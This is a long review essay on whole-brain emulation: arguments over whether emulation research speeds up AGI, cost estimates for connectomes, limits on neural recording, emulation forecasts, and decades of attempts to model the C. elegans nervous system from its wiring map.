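Randal Koene, a neuroscientist at the Carboncopies Foundation, accepts that other AI might reach AGI first and thinks emulation is worth pursuing in case it doesn't. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that AI was making a one-time burst of gains as companies spent far more on each model, switched to specialized chips and found the easy improvements in their algorithms. He thought that by the end of the decade companies might have computing clusters that cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and could hardly go much further. If that didn't produce AGI, he expected progress to become much slower.

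Koene infers that AGI would then depend on new ideas, and that these might have to come from the human brain. He wants researchers to study the whole brain because he thinks its abilities depend on different regions combining different methods. He also wants them to emulate real circuits from detailed scans, so that they can follow a single thought from beginning to end instead of relying on correlations.

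Koene wrote that a few years would show whether AI was stalling. By December 2026 it was not stalling, and METR's estimate suggests that progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic. Byrnes's first post used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a pattern that nobody had managed to explain in 150 years. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician proved it using the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

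The scenario that Koene wanted to insure against therefore looks much less likely than it did in 2024. It is still possible, because the burst of investment has not ended and Aschenbrenner expected it to last into the early 2030s. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) collects many forecasts whose dates moved earlier that autumn, including Patel's new forecast of superintelligence by 2030, but it also has a section on skeptics.

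A hedge against an unlikely event can be worthwhile if it takes few resources, but this one would help only late if it required a complete human emulation. Koene has the next decade in mind, and the likely benefits in that time are insights from partly understood circuits, which AI developers could use. Koene counts this as a benefit, but it is the same outcome that the harm argument treats as a danger.

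Because AI is advancing so quickly, Schons now puts more weight on other uses when he argues for emulation, such as running some mental health experiments on a computer, or studying how the brain solves computational problems so that people can apply its solutions elsewhere. The second use could also help AI developers.

### Mapping the wiring early

Byrnes thinks most projects aimed at a whole human emulation would do harm, but he makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He has argued since 2023 that faster mapping would be good for safety, partly because it could narrow the gap between brain-like AI and emulation. If a complete human wiring map already existed when researchers worked out how the brain learns, an emulation might follow soon after. He doesn't think this is assured, since the map could omit something essential, for example, or a person's memories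 might not translate cleanly into a form that suits a computer.

Byrnes's other reason is that he expects wiring maps to help with safety much more than with AI capabilities. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he describes a connectome as a snapshot. It might reveal what an animal has learned, but it gives little information about how the animal learns something new, which is what AI developers would want to know. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimeter of it in detail, so he expects a map of the whole brain to add little to what is known about how the cortex learns.

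Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits behind innate drives, including whatever makes people capable of kindness, and that engineers would want to understand these circuits before building a human-like AI. He estimates that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that laboratories carefully characterize about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show which groups to study first, but it wouldn't replace the experiments.

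The proponent of the harm argument is not convinced, and thinks that publishing a mouse connectome would probably make it significantly easier to build a partial emulation, and that AI safety researchers have a poor record of judging which of their discoveries will speed up AI. The proponent mainly wants to delay AGI, while Byrnes is willing to accept a small acceleration in return for enough progress on making it safe.

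Byrnes has the better case on the narrower question of how much a connectome reveals. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that wiring alone often does not determine a network's activity, so someone with only the wiring map would still have to do most of the modeling. But this also weakens his first reason, because a team building an emulation would face the same problem.

### An estimate of one day

The author of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tried to calculate how much emulation research would speed up AI. The estimate, for an investment of $100 million, comes down to a simple formula:

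speed-up in years = F × (investment ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

F is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. To estimate it, the memo classifies 20 major innovations in deep learning, the method behind current AI, by how much neuroscience influenced them. It credits neuroscience with a strong influence on two, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to process images. Five show a weak connection, and the other 13 show none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the innovations with any connection are decades old, so the author settles on a central value of 3 per cent for F.

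The memo puts yearly spending on relevant neuroscience at $1 billion to $2 billion, which makes $100 million about 7 per cent of a year's total. The result is

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days.

The answer does not depend on how far away AGI is. If AGI is further away, neuroscience has more AI progress to contribute to, but $100 million is also a smaller share of total spending.

The harm argument could still hold even if every number in this rough calculation is right, because the memo averages over past research, most of which was far from a working emulation, while the harm argument is about what happens as a project gets close. The memo partly allows for this by considering a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that would bring AGI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, or an F of 10 per cent. Even with the highest figure for the investment's share,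 the speed-up is only about four days.

But $100 million would not buy the first human emulation, which Schons expects to cost tens of billions. If the speed-up grew in proportion to the money, a $30 billion project would bring AGI forward by about eight months, and a project that was succeeding might bring it forward by more. The memo therefore gives a good reason not to worry about modest grants, but it doesn't show that a project capable of emulating a person would be harmless.

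### Hard interpretation means fewer leaks

The view that brain data will take decades to interpret is hard to reconcile with the harm argument, because if nobody can turn the data into working models, there will be no powerful partial emulations for AI companies to take. One commenter on the harm post argues that even a perfect recording of a brain might not reveal much about how it works, since developers of current AI can read every activation inside a model and still don't understand the algorithms it has learned.

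The mouse example avoids this objection because the rival who enlarges the cortex model doesn't need to know how it works, only that it is good enough to train further. Leaks of this sort depend on model fitting. If fitting is very hard, little will leak from partial emulations, and a whole emulation will be a long way off. If fitting is easy, leaks become a danger, but the gap between partial and whole emulations might also be short. The harm argument is strongest if researchers learn to model some useful parts of the brain well and then get stuck on the others for years.

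Byrnes's argument also requires that people can explain in outline how the cortex learns, even though they can't work out the details. If such an outline is possible, AI developers could use it without building a partial emulation. Otherwise, his route to brain-like AI won't work, and AGI would have to come from methods that draw little on the brain.

AI companies are already using such methods, so the argument from dates doesn't depend on how hard brain data are to interpret. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, AI will overtake human researchers before anyone has a partial emulation worth taking. The harm argument would then matter mainly if governments had paused AI development, because emulation research could continue during the pause and supply the missing ideas.

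## How long wiring maps and neural recordings will take

Neuroscientists can now map the wiring of a fly's whole nervous system, and they have a plausible plan for doing the same with a mouse if they get the funding. They have no comparable plan for recording every neuron in a mouse. Estimates of when large brains will be emulated therefore depend on both mapping, which is a fairly predictable engineering problem, and recording, which may run into physical limits.

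### What the finished maps cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million in all. Recent maps of larval zebrafish have cost about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold in about 39 years, halving about every 5.3 years on average.

Schons calculates that a billion-dollar project could map a whole mouse brain at $10 per neuron, or a human brain at $0.01. If costs kept falling from $100 per neuron at the old pace, they would reach $10 in about 18 years and $0.01 in about 70. These estimates are optimistic, because mouse neurons are much larger than fish neurons, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron. Starting from $1,000, costs would take 35 years to reach $10. Completing a mouse connectome within a decade would require new methods that cut costs faster than the trend.

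By early 2026, according to Schons, researchers had completed the wiring diagrams of nine more worms and two fruit flies. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that the map of the female fly's brain, finished in 2024, took over a decade. MRC LMB and its partners published the final version of the map of the male fly's nervous system on 3 September 2026. It is the first to include a brain and nerve cord joined by an intact neck, so researchers can use it to follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

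*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven electron microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimeters of tissue, in cubes 8 nanometers on a side. Making the connectome also took 44 person-years of labor, or about half an hour per neuron.

The map is "complete" in that it contains essentially every neuron anyone could trace, but it doesn't contain every connection. Software found 312 million receiving sites, but only 40.1 per cent of the connections join two proofread neurons. The sending side belongs to a proofread neuron in 94 per cent of cases, but the receiving side does in only 42 per cent. The team checked every fragment with more than 100 connections, so many of the missing partners are presumably on smaller fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. About 18 per cent of the synapses the software reports are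 false, and it misses about 19 per cent of the real ones.

Berg and colleagues say the map is about as complete as earlier ones, or more so. The gaps may matter little for tracing pathways, but they could matter more for an emulation. A model that takes synapse counts as connection strengths will still get the relative strengths roughly right if the missing connections are a random sample, but it will be systematically wrong if some kinds of neuron lose more connections than others.

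The zebrafish should be next. By September 2025, researchers had imaged several whole larval brains and finished the automated tracing, and people were proofreading the results. The project at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded a fish's neural activity before mapping its brain. By then it had cost more than $10 million since 2019 and taken hundreds of attempts, and its researchers expected to finish the connectome in 2026. In September 2026, Google Research still described its work on fish and mice as ongoing.

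In mammals, the largest maps with this much detail cover samples of about a cubic millimeter. The MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. A similar sample of human cortex came from a patient's surgery. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* calls it rare because many studies of human brain anatomy use diseased tissue. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of such a sample, and a human brain about 1.2 million times.

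### Two prices for a mouse connectome

In 2023 Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse connectome. Schons remembers finding the idea of brain emulation absurd after seeing that estimate, but published a far lower one in 2026.

| | Wellcome, 2023 | Schons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years | Cheaper light microscopes and expanded tissue |
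| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | Almost fully automated |
| Total time | Up to 17 years | About five years |
| Total cost | Mostly proofreading | $100 million |

Both columns are projections. Nobody appears to have imaged a whole mouse brain at the resolution needed to see synapses. In May 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was still inviting proposals for technology that could eventually do so.

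The imaging half of Wellcome's estimate looks feasible. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters contains 5 × 10¹⁷ cubes 10 nanometers on a side. At one byte each, they would fill 500 petabytes, the figure Wellcome gave. To image them all in five years, twenty microscopes would each have to capture about 160 million cubes per second. Microscopes with many electron beams already capture 100 to 200 million. The seven microscopes that imaged the male fly averaged about 0.7 million each, but they used a slow method that mills the tissue away in very thin layers, because flies have finer fibers than mice.

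Proofreading is much harder to estimate. Wellcome put the manual work at about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron for 70 million neurons. That is close to the time spent on the human sample, where experts took over 3.5 hours per neuron. But Schons says a large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, and at $1,000 per neuron the bill would be $70 billion, several times Wellcome's highest figure. The gap probably reflects different assumptions about how thoroughly people would correct each neuron, since following every branch takes far longer than fixing the worst errors.

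For a human brain, even the lower rate is out of the question:

3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons ≈ 300 billion hours

That would take 150 million people a year of full-time work. Mapping a human connectome, and probably a mouse one, is possible only if software does nearly all of this work.

### Software, barcodes and swollen tissue

Schons credits three developments with making the lower price possible. One is PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that Google Research released in May 2025. Older software matches fragments largely by the images near the gap between them. PATHFINDER also checks whether the combined cell would look like a neuron. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of human-checked reconstructions to recognize how real neurons branch and curve, and how their parts compare in size. The network scores each proposed join and rejects those that would produce implausible shapes.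 Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

Dividing Wellcome's proofreading bill by 80 leaves $90 million to $260 million. A second estimate uses PATHFINDER's reported speed of 67,200 cubic micrometers per hour. If those are hours of human work, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. At Wellcome's implied wages, that would cost $260 million to $780 million, three times the first estimate. Either way, the proofreading bill falls from billions to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is still too high for a $100 million map.

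The nonprofit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers deliver genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Antibodies then stain each protein a different color. If an axon disappears into a damaged patch and two candidates emerge on the other side, software can pick the one with the matching combination. Twenty proteins, each present or absent, would give about a million combinations. A mouse has more neurons than that, but software only has to distinguish a fragment from others nearby.

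E11 Bio (2024) says proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost of a mouse connectome. It has a stake in that claim because its technology is designed to reduce proofreading. In its own adaptation of Wellcome's numbers, proofreading's share is about 95 per cent if it costs $21 billion, but nearer 86 per cent if it costs $7 billion. The rest includes $800 million over two years to align the images and trace the neurons automatically. With imaging and the proofreading still needed after using PATHFINDER, the total would be $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion. Reducing that to $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging and computing.

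Expansion microscopy swells tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Swelling it 20-fold in each direction moves two points from 10 nanometers apart to 200, about the smallest separation a light microscope can distinguish. The drawback is that the volume grows 8,000-fold, so a mouse brain of half a milliliter becomes 4 liters of gel, and a human brain would become nearly 10,000 liters.

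The best demonstration so far is LICONN, a version of expansion microscopy developed in Austria with Google. It resolves details about 20 nanometers across and 50 nanometers in depth, and it imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain in 6.5 hours on an ordinary laboratory microscope. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, and 75 would take about five years. Each microscope costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so 75 might cost $20 million to $30 million. Faster optics would reduce the number needed, but reading many barcode colors would mean imaging the same tissue several times.

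So the $100 million figure has some basis, but it depends on all three methods working together on a volume 500,000 times larger than LICONN's sample. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome will cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, because the first project has to buy the microscopes. That seems a better guide to the first map's cost.

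One map would not be enough for emulation. Wellcome's report also recommends mapping many smaller volumes of brain from mice whose neural activity researchers have recorded or whose molecules they have labeled.

### BRAIN CONNECTS

The main public effort to map a mouse brain is BRAIN CONNECTS, which NIH launched in 2023 with 11 grants worth a projected $150 million over five years. Five support electron microscopy of the mouse brain. Three support methods that mark neurons with DNA or RNA barcodes and read them by sequencing, and the other three support imaging the brains of humans and other primates.

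The largest mouse samples will be much bigger than anything scientists have mapped so far. One center plans to image 10 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, including the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory. The whole brain is 50 times larger, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* grant summary. Schons says the program aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

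The program is still developing its tools. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, a call for proposals from May 2026, describes a ten-year program whose first five years are for building the capability. NIH expects whole-brain mapping to become possible in the second five years, "if not earlier". The call offers about $10 million in its first year for three to six projects, with the earliest starting in April 2027.

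It also sets a much lower standard for people than for mice. Mouse methods must be able to show synaptic connections between individual cells, while human methods need only show which regions send axons to which others. Such a map is useful for planning brain surgery, but no one could build an emulation from it, so even if every goal were met by 2033, work on a synapse-level human connectome would not have started.

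Funding is also a problem. The New York Times (2025) reported that charting an entire mouse brain would take decades or centuries with the methods then in use, so the program depends on inventing better ones. Congress cut funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the parent program, by 40 per cent in 2024, and a bill signed in March 2025 cut it by another 20 per cent. If the second cut was taken from the already reduced budget, the initiative lost just over half its funding in two years.

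Some of the field's leaders have other priorities. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly connectome, told The New York Times that projects like that one need predictable funding. By October 2026 he had decided not to look for another "Mount Everest" to map. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he is instead building a service to image smaller samples for biologists who lack the equipment.

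If the new methods work and someone pays for them, it seems reasonable to expect a mouse connectome in the second half of the 2030s. *The Mind of a Mouse*, an earlier paper, proposed that running many microscopes in parallel might complete the job in years rather than decades. Parallel imaging is still the way to do it, so the date depends heavily on the budget.

Mapping a human brain would be prohibitively expensive. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the human brain's volume at 2,400 times a mouse's. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging cost for a mouse brain by that ratio gives $480 billion to $720 billion, excluding tracing. Schons's cheaper methods would bring the cost of the first human connectome down to around $100 billion.

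### The gap in recording

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has also grown quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues compare each method's capacity in 2008 and now.

| Method | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | A few hundred | Several thousand |
| Calcium imaging | A few thousand | About a million, in mouse cortex |
| Voltage imaging | Hundreds | Tens of thousands |

Allowing for how often each neuron is sampled, they estimate that the total flow of data has grown about a hundredfold. The largest optical recordings now take in a million neurons about 20 times a second:

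1,000,000 × 20 = 2 × 10⁷ samples per second

Schons assumes that a full recording would sample every neuron 200 times a second, often enough to separate most spikes. For a mouse that means

70,000,000 × 200 = 1.4 × 10¹⁰ samples per second,

which is 700 times as many. If the flow of data keeps growing a hundredfold every 17 years, closing the gap will take

17 × log(700) ÷ log(100) ≈ 24 years.

On this trend, neural recordings would reach the sampling rate needed for a mouse brain in about 2049. A human brain would need 1.7 × 10¹³ samples per second, which the same trend would reach in the mid-2070s.

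Estimates of when a full mouse brain recording will be possible depend on which past trend one extrapolates. The Allen Institute says recording technology captures about 100 times as many neurons as it did 25 years ago, and at that pace a full mouse recording would be about 36 years away. Schons starts from the 1980s, when electrodes could sample perhaps five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 samples per second. The increase to 2 × 10⁷ samples per second is 20,000-fold in about 40 years, a pace that would put a full mouse recording 26 years away.

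These trends are weak evidence about whether the last 700-fold gain is possible. The million-neuron recordings come from the cortex, which lies at the surface of a mouse's brain and is the easiest part to reach with light. Future gains would have to come from deeper tissue, where the methods behind past gains stop working.

### Light, heat and crowded probes

The main obstacle to optical recording is scattering. As a laser beam passes through brain tissue, the light still traveling straight enough to form a sharp focus falls off exponentially with depth:

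I(z) = I₀ × e^(−z/ℓ)

Here I₀ is the light at the surface, z is the depth and ℓ is the distance over which the unscattered light falls to 37 per cent. A typical ℓ for the near-infrared light used in mouse cortex is 0.2 millimeters, so focusing 3 millimeters down instead of 1 leaves about 22,000 times less usable light. A laser strong enough to compensate would heat the brain, which can safely warm by no more than a degree or two. Longer wavelengths scatter less and so reach deeper, but the loss is still exponential and a mouse's brain is several millimeters deep.

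Fluorescence also limits recording speed. A typical fluorescent protein takes about 3 nanoseconds to give off light after a laser pulse, so a single beam moving from neuron to neuron can take at most about 300 million readings per second. Recording a whole mouse brain requires 14 billion per second. Even if one pulse were enough for each reading, the microscope would have to use more than 40 beams at once, and every extra beam adds heat.

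Electrodes avoid the scattering, but they take up space. A good probe records up to about 1,000 neurons, so recording a whole mouse brain would take at least 70,000 probes. Neuropixels, the most widely used kind, has a shank 70 micrometers wide and 24 thick. With 5 millimeters of each shank inside the brain, 70,000 of them would take up about 590 cubic millimeters, more than the volume of the brain itself. Probes would have to be many times thinner for the tissue around them to work normally.

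Methods that need no surgery, such as functional MRI, cover a whole human brain but can't distinguish single neurons. Recording can fail even in tiny animals because they move. A crawling worm's head is 50 micrometers wide and swings by nearly twice that distance every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Even the best recordings capture less than a third of the neurons in a worm that can move freely.

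These limits apply to existing kinds of instrument, and somebody may invent a better one. If nobody does, emulating a large brain will depend on the rule that Zanichelli and colleagues hope to find for inferring function from structure.

Another response is to choose an animal that light can pass through. The Janelia Research Campus, which helped to make the fly maps, is starting a project to image the whole brain of *Danionella*, a transparent fish. Janelia is also giving its rodent laboratories about three years to finish their projects, according to a summary of McMurray's reporting in *Janelia Research Campus phases out rodent work*. The fish project should improve the data on small vertebrate brains, but one of the field's leading institutes will do less work on mice.

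### Forecasts and their error bars

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast, based on conversations with dozens of experts and on trends in the technology.

| Emulation | Optimistic date | Possible delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2029–2034 | Not given | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | 10 years | $1 billion, possibly $10 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years | Tens of billions of dollars, possibly ten times more |

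Schons calls the budgets and dates for the larger brains optimistic, and all the stated errors would make the dates later and the costs higher. The range for a human emulation extends to the late 2090s, so the late 2040s are near its early end. For the mouse and human forecasts, Schons also assumes that a small brain has already been emulated successfully, but doesn't say how likely that is.

At current prices, the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, more than the tens of billions that Schons allows for the entire human emulation. The forecast therefore depends on microscopes and data storage becoming several times cheaper by the 2040s.

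Its dates also come too early for complete recordings. If the trend since 2008 continues, nobody will record a whole mouse brain until about 2049 or a human one until the 2070s, yet Schons suggests a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. These dates are possible only if researchers can infer the missing activity from structure, an approach Schons calls speculative and underexplored. If it fails, the schedule will depend on the physical limits on recording, and decades of delay would be unsurprising.

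The Allen Institute's similar forecast comes from an article about the report that Schons led and the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, so it is not independent support.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as its recent progress suggests. Chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be prepared, stained and imaged, and a project has dozens of steps that must happen in order. This argument is persuasive for any single brain, since software can't make a gel swell faster. But AI has already removed much of the labor that made up most of Wellcome's estimate, and more microscopes can shorten the imaging. The slowest part may be repeating the whole process each time researchers discover that they failed to measure something important.

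Earlier forecasts are a reason for caution about predicted dates for whole emulations. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said in a TED talk that scientists could build a detailed model of a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023 without producing such a model. Sandberg and Bostrom's slower forecast for computer hardware did better. It extrapolated from prices and didn't depend on anyone making a discovery.

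If Schons is right, at least one forecast of mapping costs erred in the other direction, because Wellcome's total was about 70 to 200 times too high. Nobody will know whether he is right until someone maps a much larger piece of mouse brain. BRAIN CONNECTS is due to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and the hours of proofreading required will show whether PATHFINDER's savings hold at that scale.

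## Forty years of trying to model the worm from its wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* is the longest-running test of how quickly a wiring map leads to a working model. Its map was published in 1986, and as of late 2026 no published emulation of the worm has passed a serious test.

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. Zanichelli and colleagues describe their map as a composite of five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. White's group had a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for tracing the neurons, so they traced them with colored pens on printed micrographs. The map did not give the strengths of the connections, which later groups estimated from the size of the synapses.

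### Worms in software

Attempts to simulate the worm's movement began in 1991. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher who is building a worm simulation, recounts what followed. Groups in Oregon and Japan published plans for more ambitious models in the late 1990s, but neither project got underway. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a simulated worm that responded to a virtual poke on the head.

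The Hiroshima group didn't know how strong the worm's connections were, so it used machine learning to find strengths that produced the right response. *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, a 2011 review, calls this "kind of cheating". The complaint is fair, because many sets of strengths would make a simulated worm back away from a poke, and the real worm has only one.

OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had assembled a team. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behavior emerges from its physiology. The project built c302, a program that generates networks of neurons from the wiring diagram at several levels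 of detail, and connected it to a simulated body with muscles and soft tissue.

The combined model can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons get no feedback about the body's movements. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, and OpenWorm had to estimate the rest from similar channels in other species. In 2015 Larson said the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal, according to *Whole brain emulation no progress on c elgans after 10 years*, a 2021 post on LessWrong. Asterisk reports no substantial progress toward a whole-brain simulation since then and attributes this to a lack of data.

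*EurekaBench* (2026) uses the program c302 to test whether AI agents can make scientific discoveries. The agents can stimulate c302's simulated neurons and cut its connections, but what they find out about the program may not be true of the worm.

Other groups modeled the brain and body together, with each affecting the other. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) modeled 279 neurons and let forces on the simulated body alter the neurons' activity. When they injected current into chosen neurons, the model moved much like a real worm.

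### Dalrymple's prediction

David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought that data from dead worms would never be enough. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the components erased and only the wires left. His project, Nemaload, was to use light to switch neurons on and off in living worms thousands of times, record how the rest of the network responded, and let software choose the next neuron to test.

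In 2011 Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. When another commenter asked for odds, he put the chance of a complete functional simulation at 76 per cent by June 2014 and 99.8 per cent by the start of 2020.

Dalrymple left the project in 2012, partly because it lacked funding. In a comment on the 2021 post, he said he had still found no publication that combined whole-system imaging with controlled stimulation of single cells, which he considered necessary. His forecast was badly overconfident, but its failure is poor evidence about how hard the worm is to model, because for most of the decade nobody completed the experiment it depended on.

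### BAAIWorm

The most detailed recent model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. It represents 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, dividing each into compartments less than 2 micrometers long with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five simulated neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and assigned properties to the others by functional group. The neurons drive a body with 96 muscles, and the body's surroundings affect the neurons. The virtual worm zigzags toward a chemical attractant as a real worm does, but it can't learn because its synapses are fixed.

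*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behavior rather than a digital twin of the whole nervous system. Even for that behavior, realistic movement is weak evidence that the neurons are modeled correctly. Brunton, Abe and colleagues demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by connecting a simulation of the worm's nervous system to the body of a fly.

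Brunton and colleagues fed readings from 148 sensors on a simulated fly into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, mixing the signals at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very much like a real fly. They say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring, because all the learning happened in the artificial network.

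BAAIWorm is more meaningful than this, since it has a worm's body and its neurons' activity resembles recordings from real worms. But the team adjusted the connections to reproduce that activity, so the resemblance isn't an independent test. A better test would be to make the same change to the model and a living worm and see whether they respond the same way.

### Switching on neurons one at a time

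*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment much like the one Dalrymple had wanted. The Princeton group engineered worms whose neurons contained a light-sensitive switch, a calcium sensor and a set of colors that identified each cell. They held an awake worm still, activated one neuron with a laser for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and filmed the other neurons in its head. Every 30 seconds they switched to another neuron.

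They did this in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, which allows at most about 9,000 stimulations. The recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs, or two-thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 of these pairs (6 per cent), activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. About 11 per cent of these effects were inhibitory. The statistical test was strict, and many other pairs responded too inconsistently to classify either way.

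Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other, as the wiring diagram would suggest, but many directly connected pairs showed no detectable influence. A response can also travel through intermediate neurons, so Randi and colleagues couldn't simply compare each response with a synapse count. They built a model of the whole network using connection strengths from the connectome, signs (excitatory or inhibitory) inferred from gene expression, and common assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the results with the real responses.

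They scored the agreement with a standard measure:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based model scored below 0, even after Randi and colleagues scaled its predictions to match the data as well as possible, so guessing the average would have predicted the size of each response more accurately. Still, pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones.

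One possible cause was that the connection strengths and signs were wrong, so Randi and colleagues fitted them to the measured responses, without adding any connections missing from the map. The agreement improved but was still poor.

Another possible cause was signaling outside the synapses, by neuropeptides and similar molecules. To test this, the group repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signaling. The mutants matched the wiring-based predictions better than normal worms did, but still not well.

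The neuron RID affects other neurons in ways the wiring diagram doesn't show. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the model predicted that stimulating it would have almost no effect on three neuron types, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The shortest routes through the wiring from RID to these cells depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four connectomes.

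The group found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only this way, about 4 per cent of the 1,310 with a reliable influence. They consider that a minimum, since many pairs may use both routes. These signals were about as fast as the others, so a model can't treat them only as a slow background influence. They may matter less in mammals, because molecules take longer to diffuse through a larger brain.

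This can't fully explain the mismatch, because the agreement was poor even in the mutants. The model's equations may be wrong, or the measurements may be too noisy for any model to fit closely. The experimenters tested some pairs only once, and the same pair could respond differently from one trial to the next. The engineered worms crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimeters per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signaling may have been abnormal too.

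Randi and colleagues used the measurements instead of the wiring diagram to build a simulation, which predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring-based model did. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* checks a model of the neurons that control forward and backward movement against the same data, by stimulating the simulated neurons one at a time and comparing their responses with the measured ones.

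### Two readings of the same failure

People who think interpretation is the bottleneck can argue that the worm should have been the easy case. Researchers have had the wiring of its 300 or so neurons for forty years, and an ordinary computer can simulate that many. If they still can't produce a working model, a complete map of a mouse or human brain might be of little use for a very long time. One commenter on the 2021 post compares such projects to walking toward a visible landmark and discovering a maze in the way.

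The other reading is that the worm's wiring map is complete but measurements of its neurons' activity are very incomplete. Recordings still cover at most about half its neurons at once, and they miss much of what those neurons do. Existing voltage sensors are poor at detecting the small, smooth voltage changes that most of the worm's neurons use as signals. One of the larger calcium datasets has only 1.7 images a second, and its sensors sit in the cell nucleus, where they capture fast signals less sharply. Electrodes are precise, but according to Asterisk a researcher can attach them to only about three neurons at a time.

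The lack of recordings still affects new models. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) notes that each experiment captures only some of the neurons, which makes it hard to learn a model of all of them. Its model therefore treats the neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behavior is known. That works for predicting movement from neural activity, but an emulation has to represent how the neurons affect each other.

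Another project gives a rough idea of how much more data might help. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a 2024 study by Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. For one type of network, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. Predicting 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a small dataset, but the error was still falling as the data grew, which suggests that the method had not reached its limit.

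Pooling data from different animals also causes a problem that another commenter on the 2021 post calls the failure of averaging. Suppose a neuron works only if two of its properties multiply to 4. One worm might have values of 1 and 4, and another 4 and 1. Both neurons would work, but a model built from the averages would have values of 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so it would behave like neither worm. Measuring more worms wouldn't help unless researchers measured both properties in the same animal.

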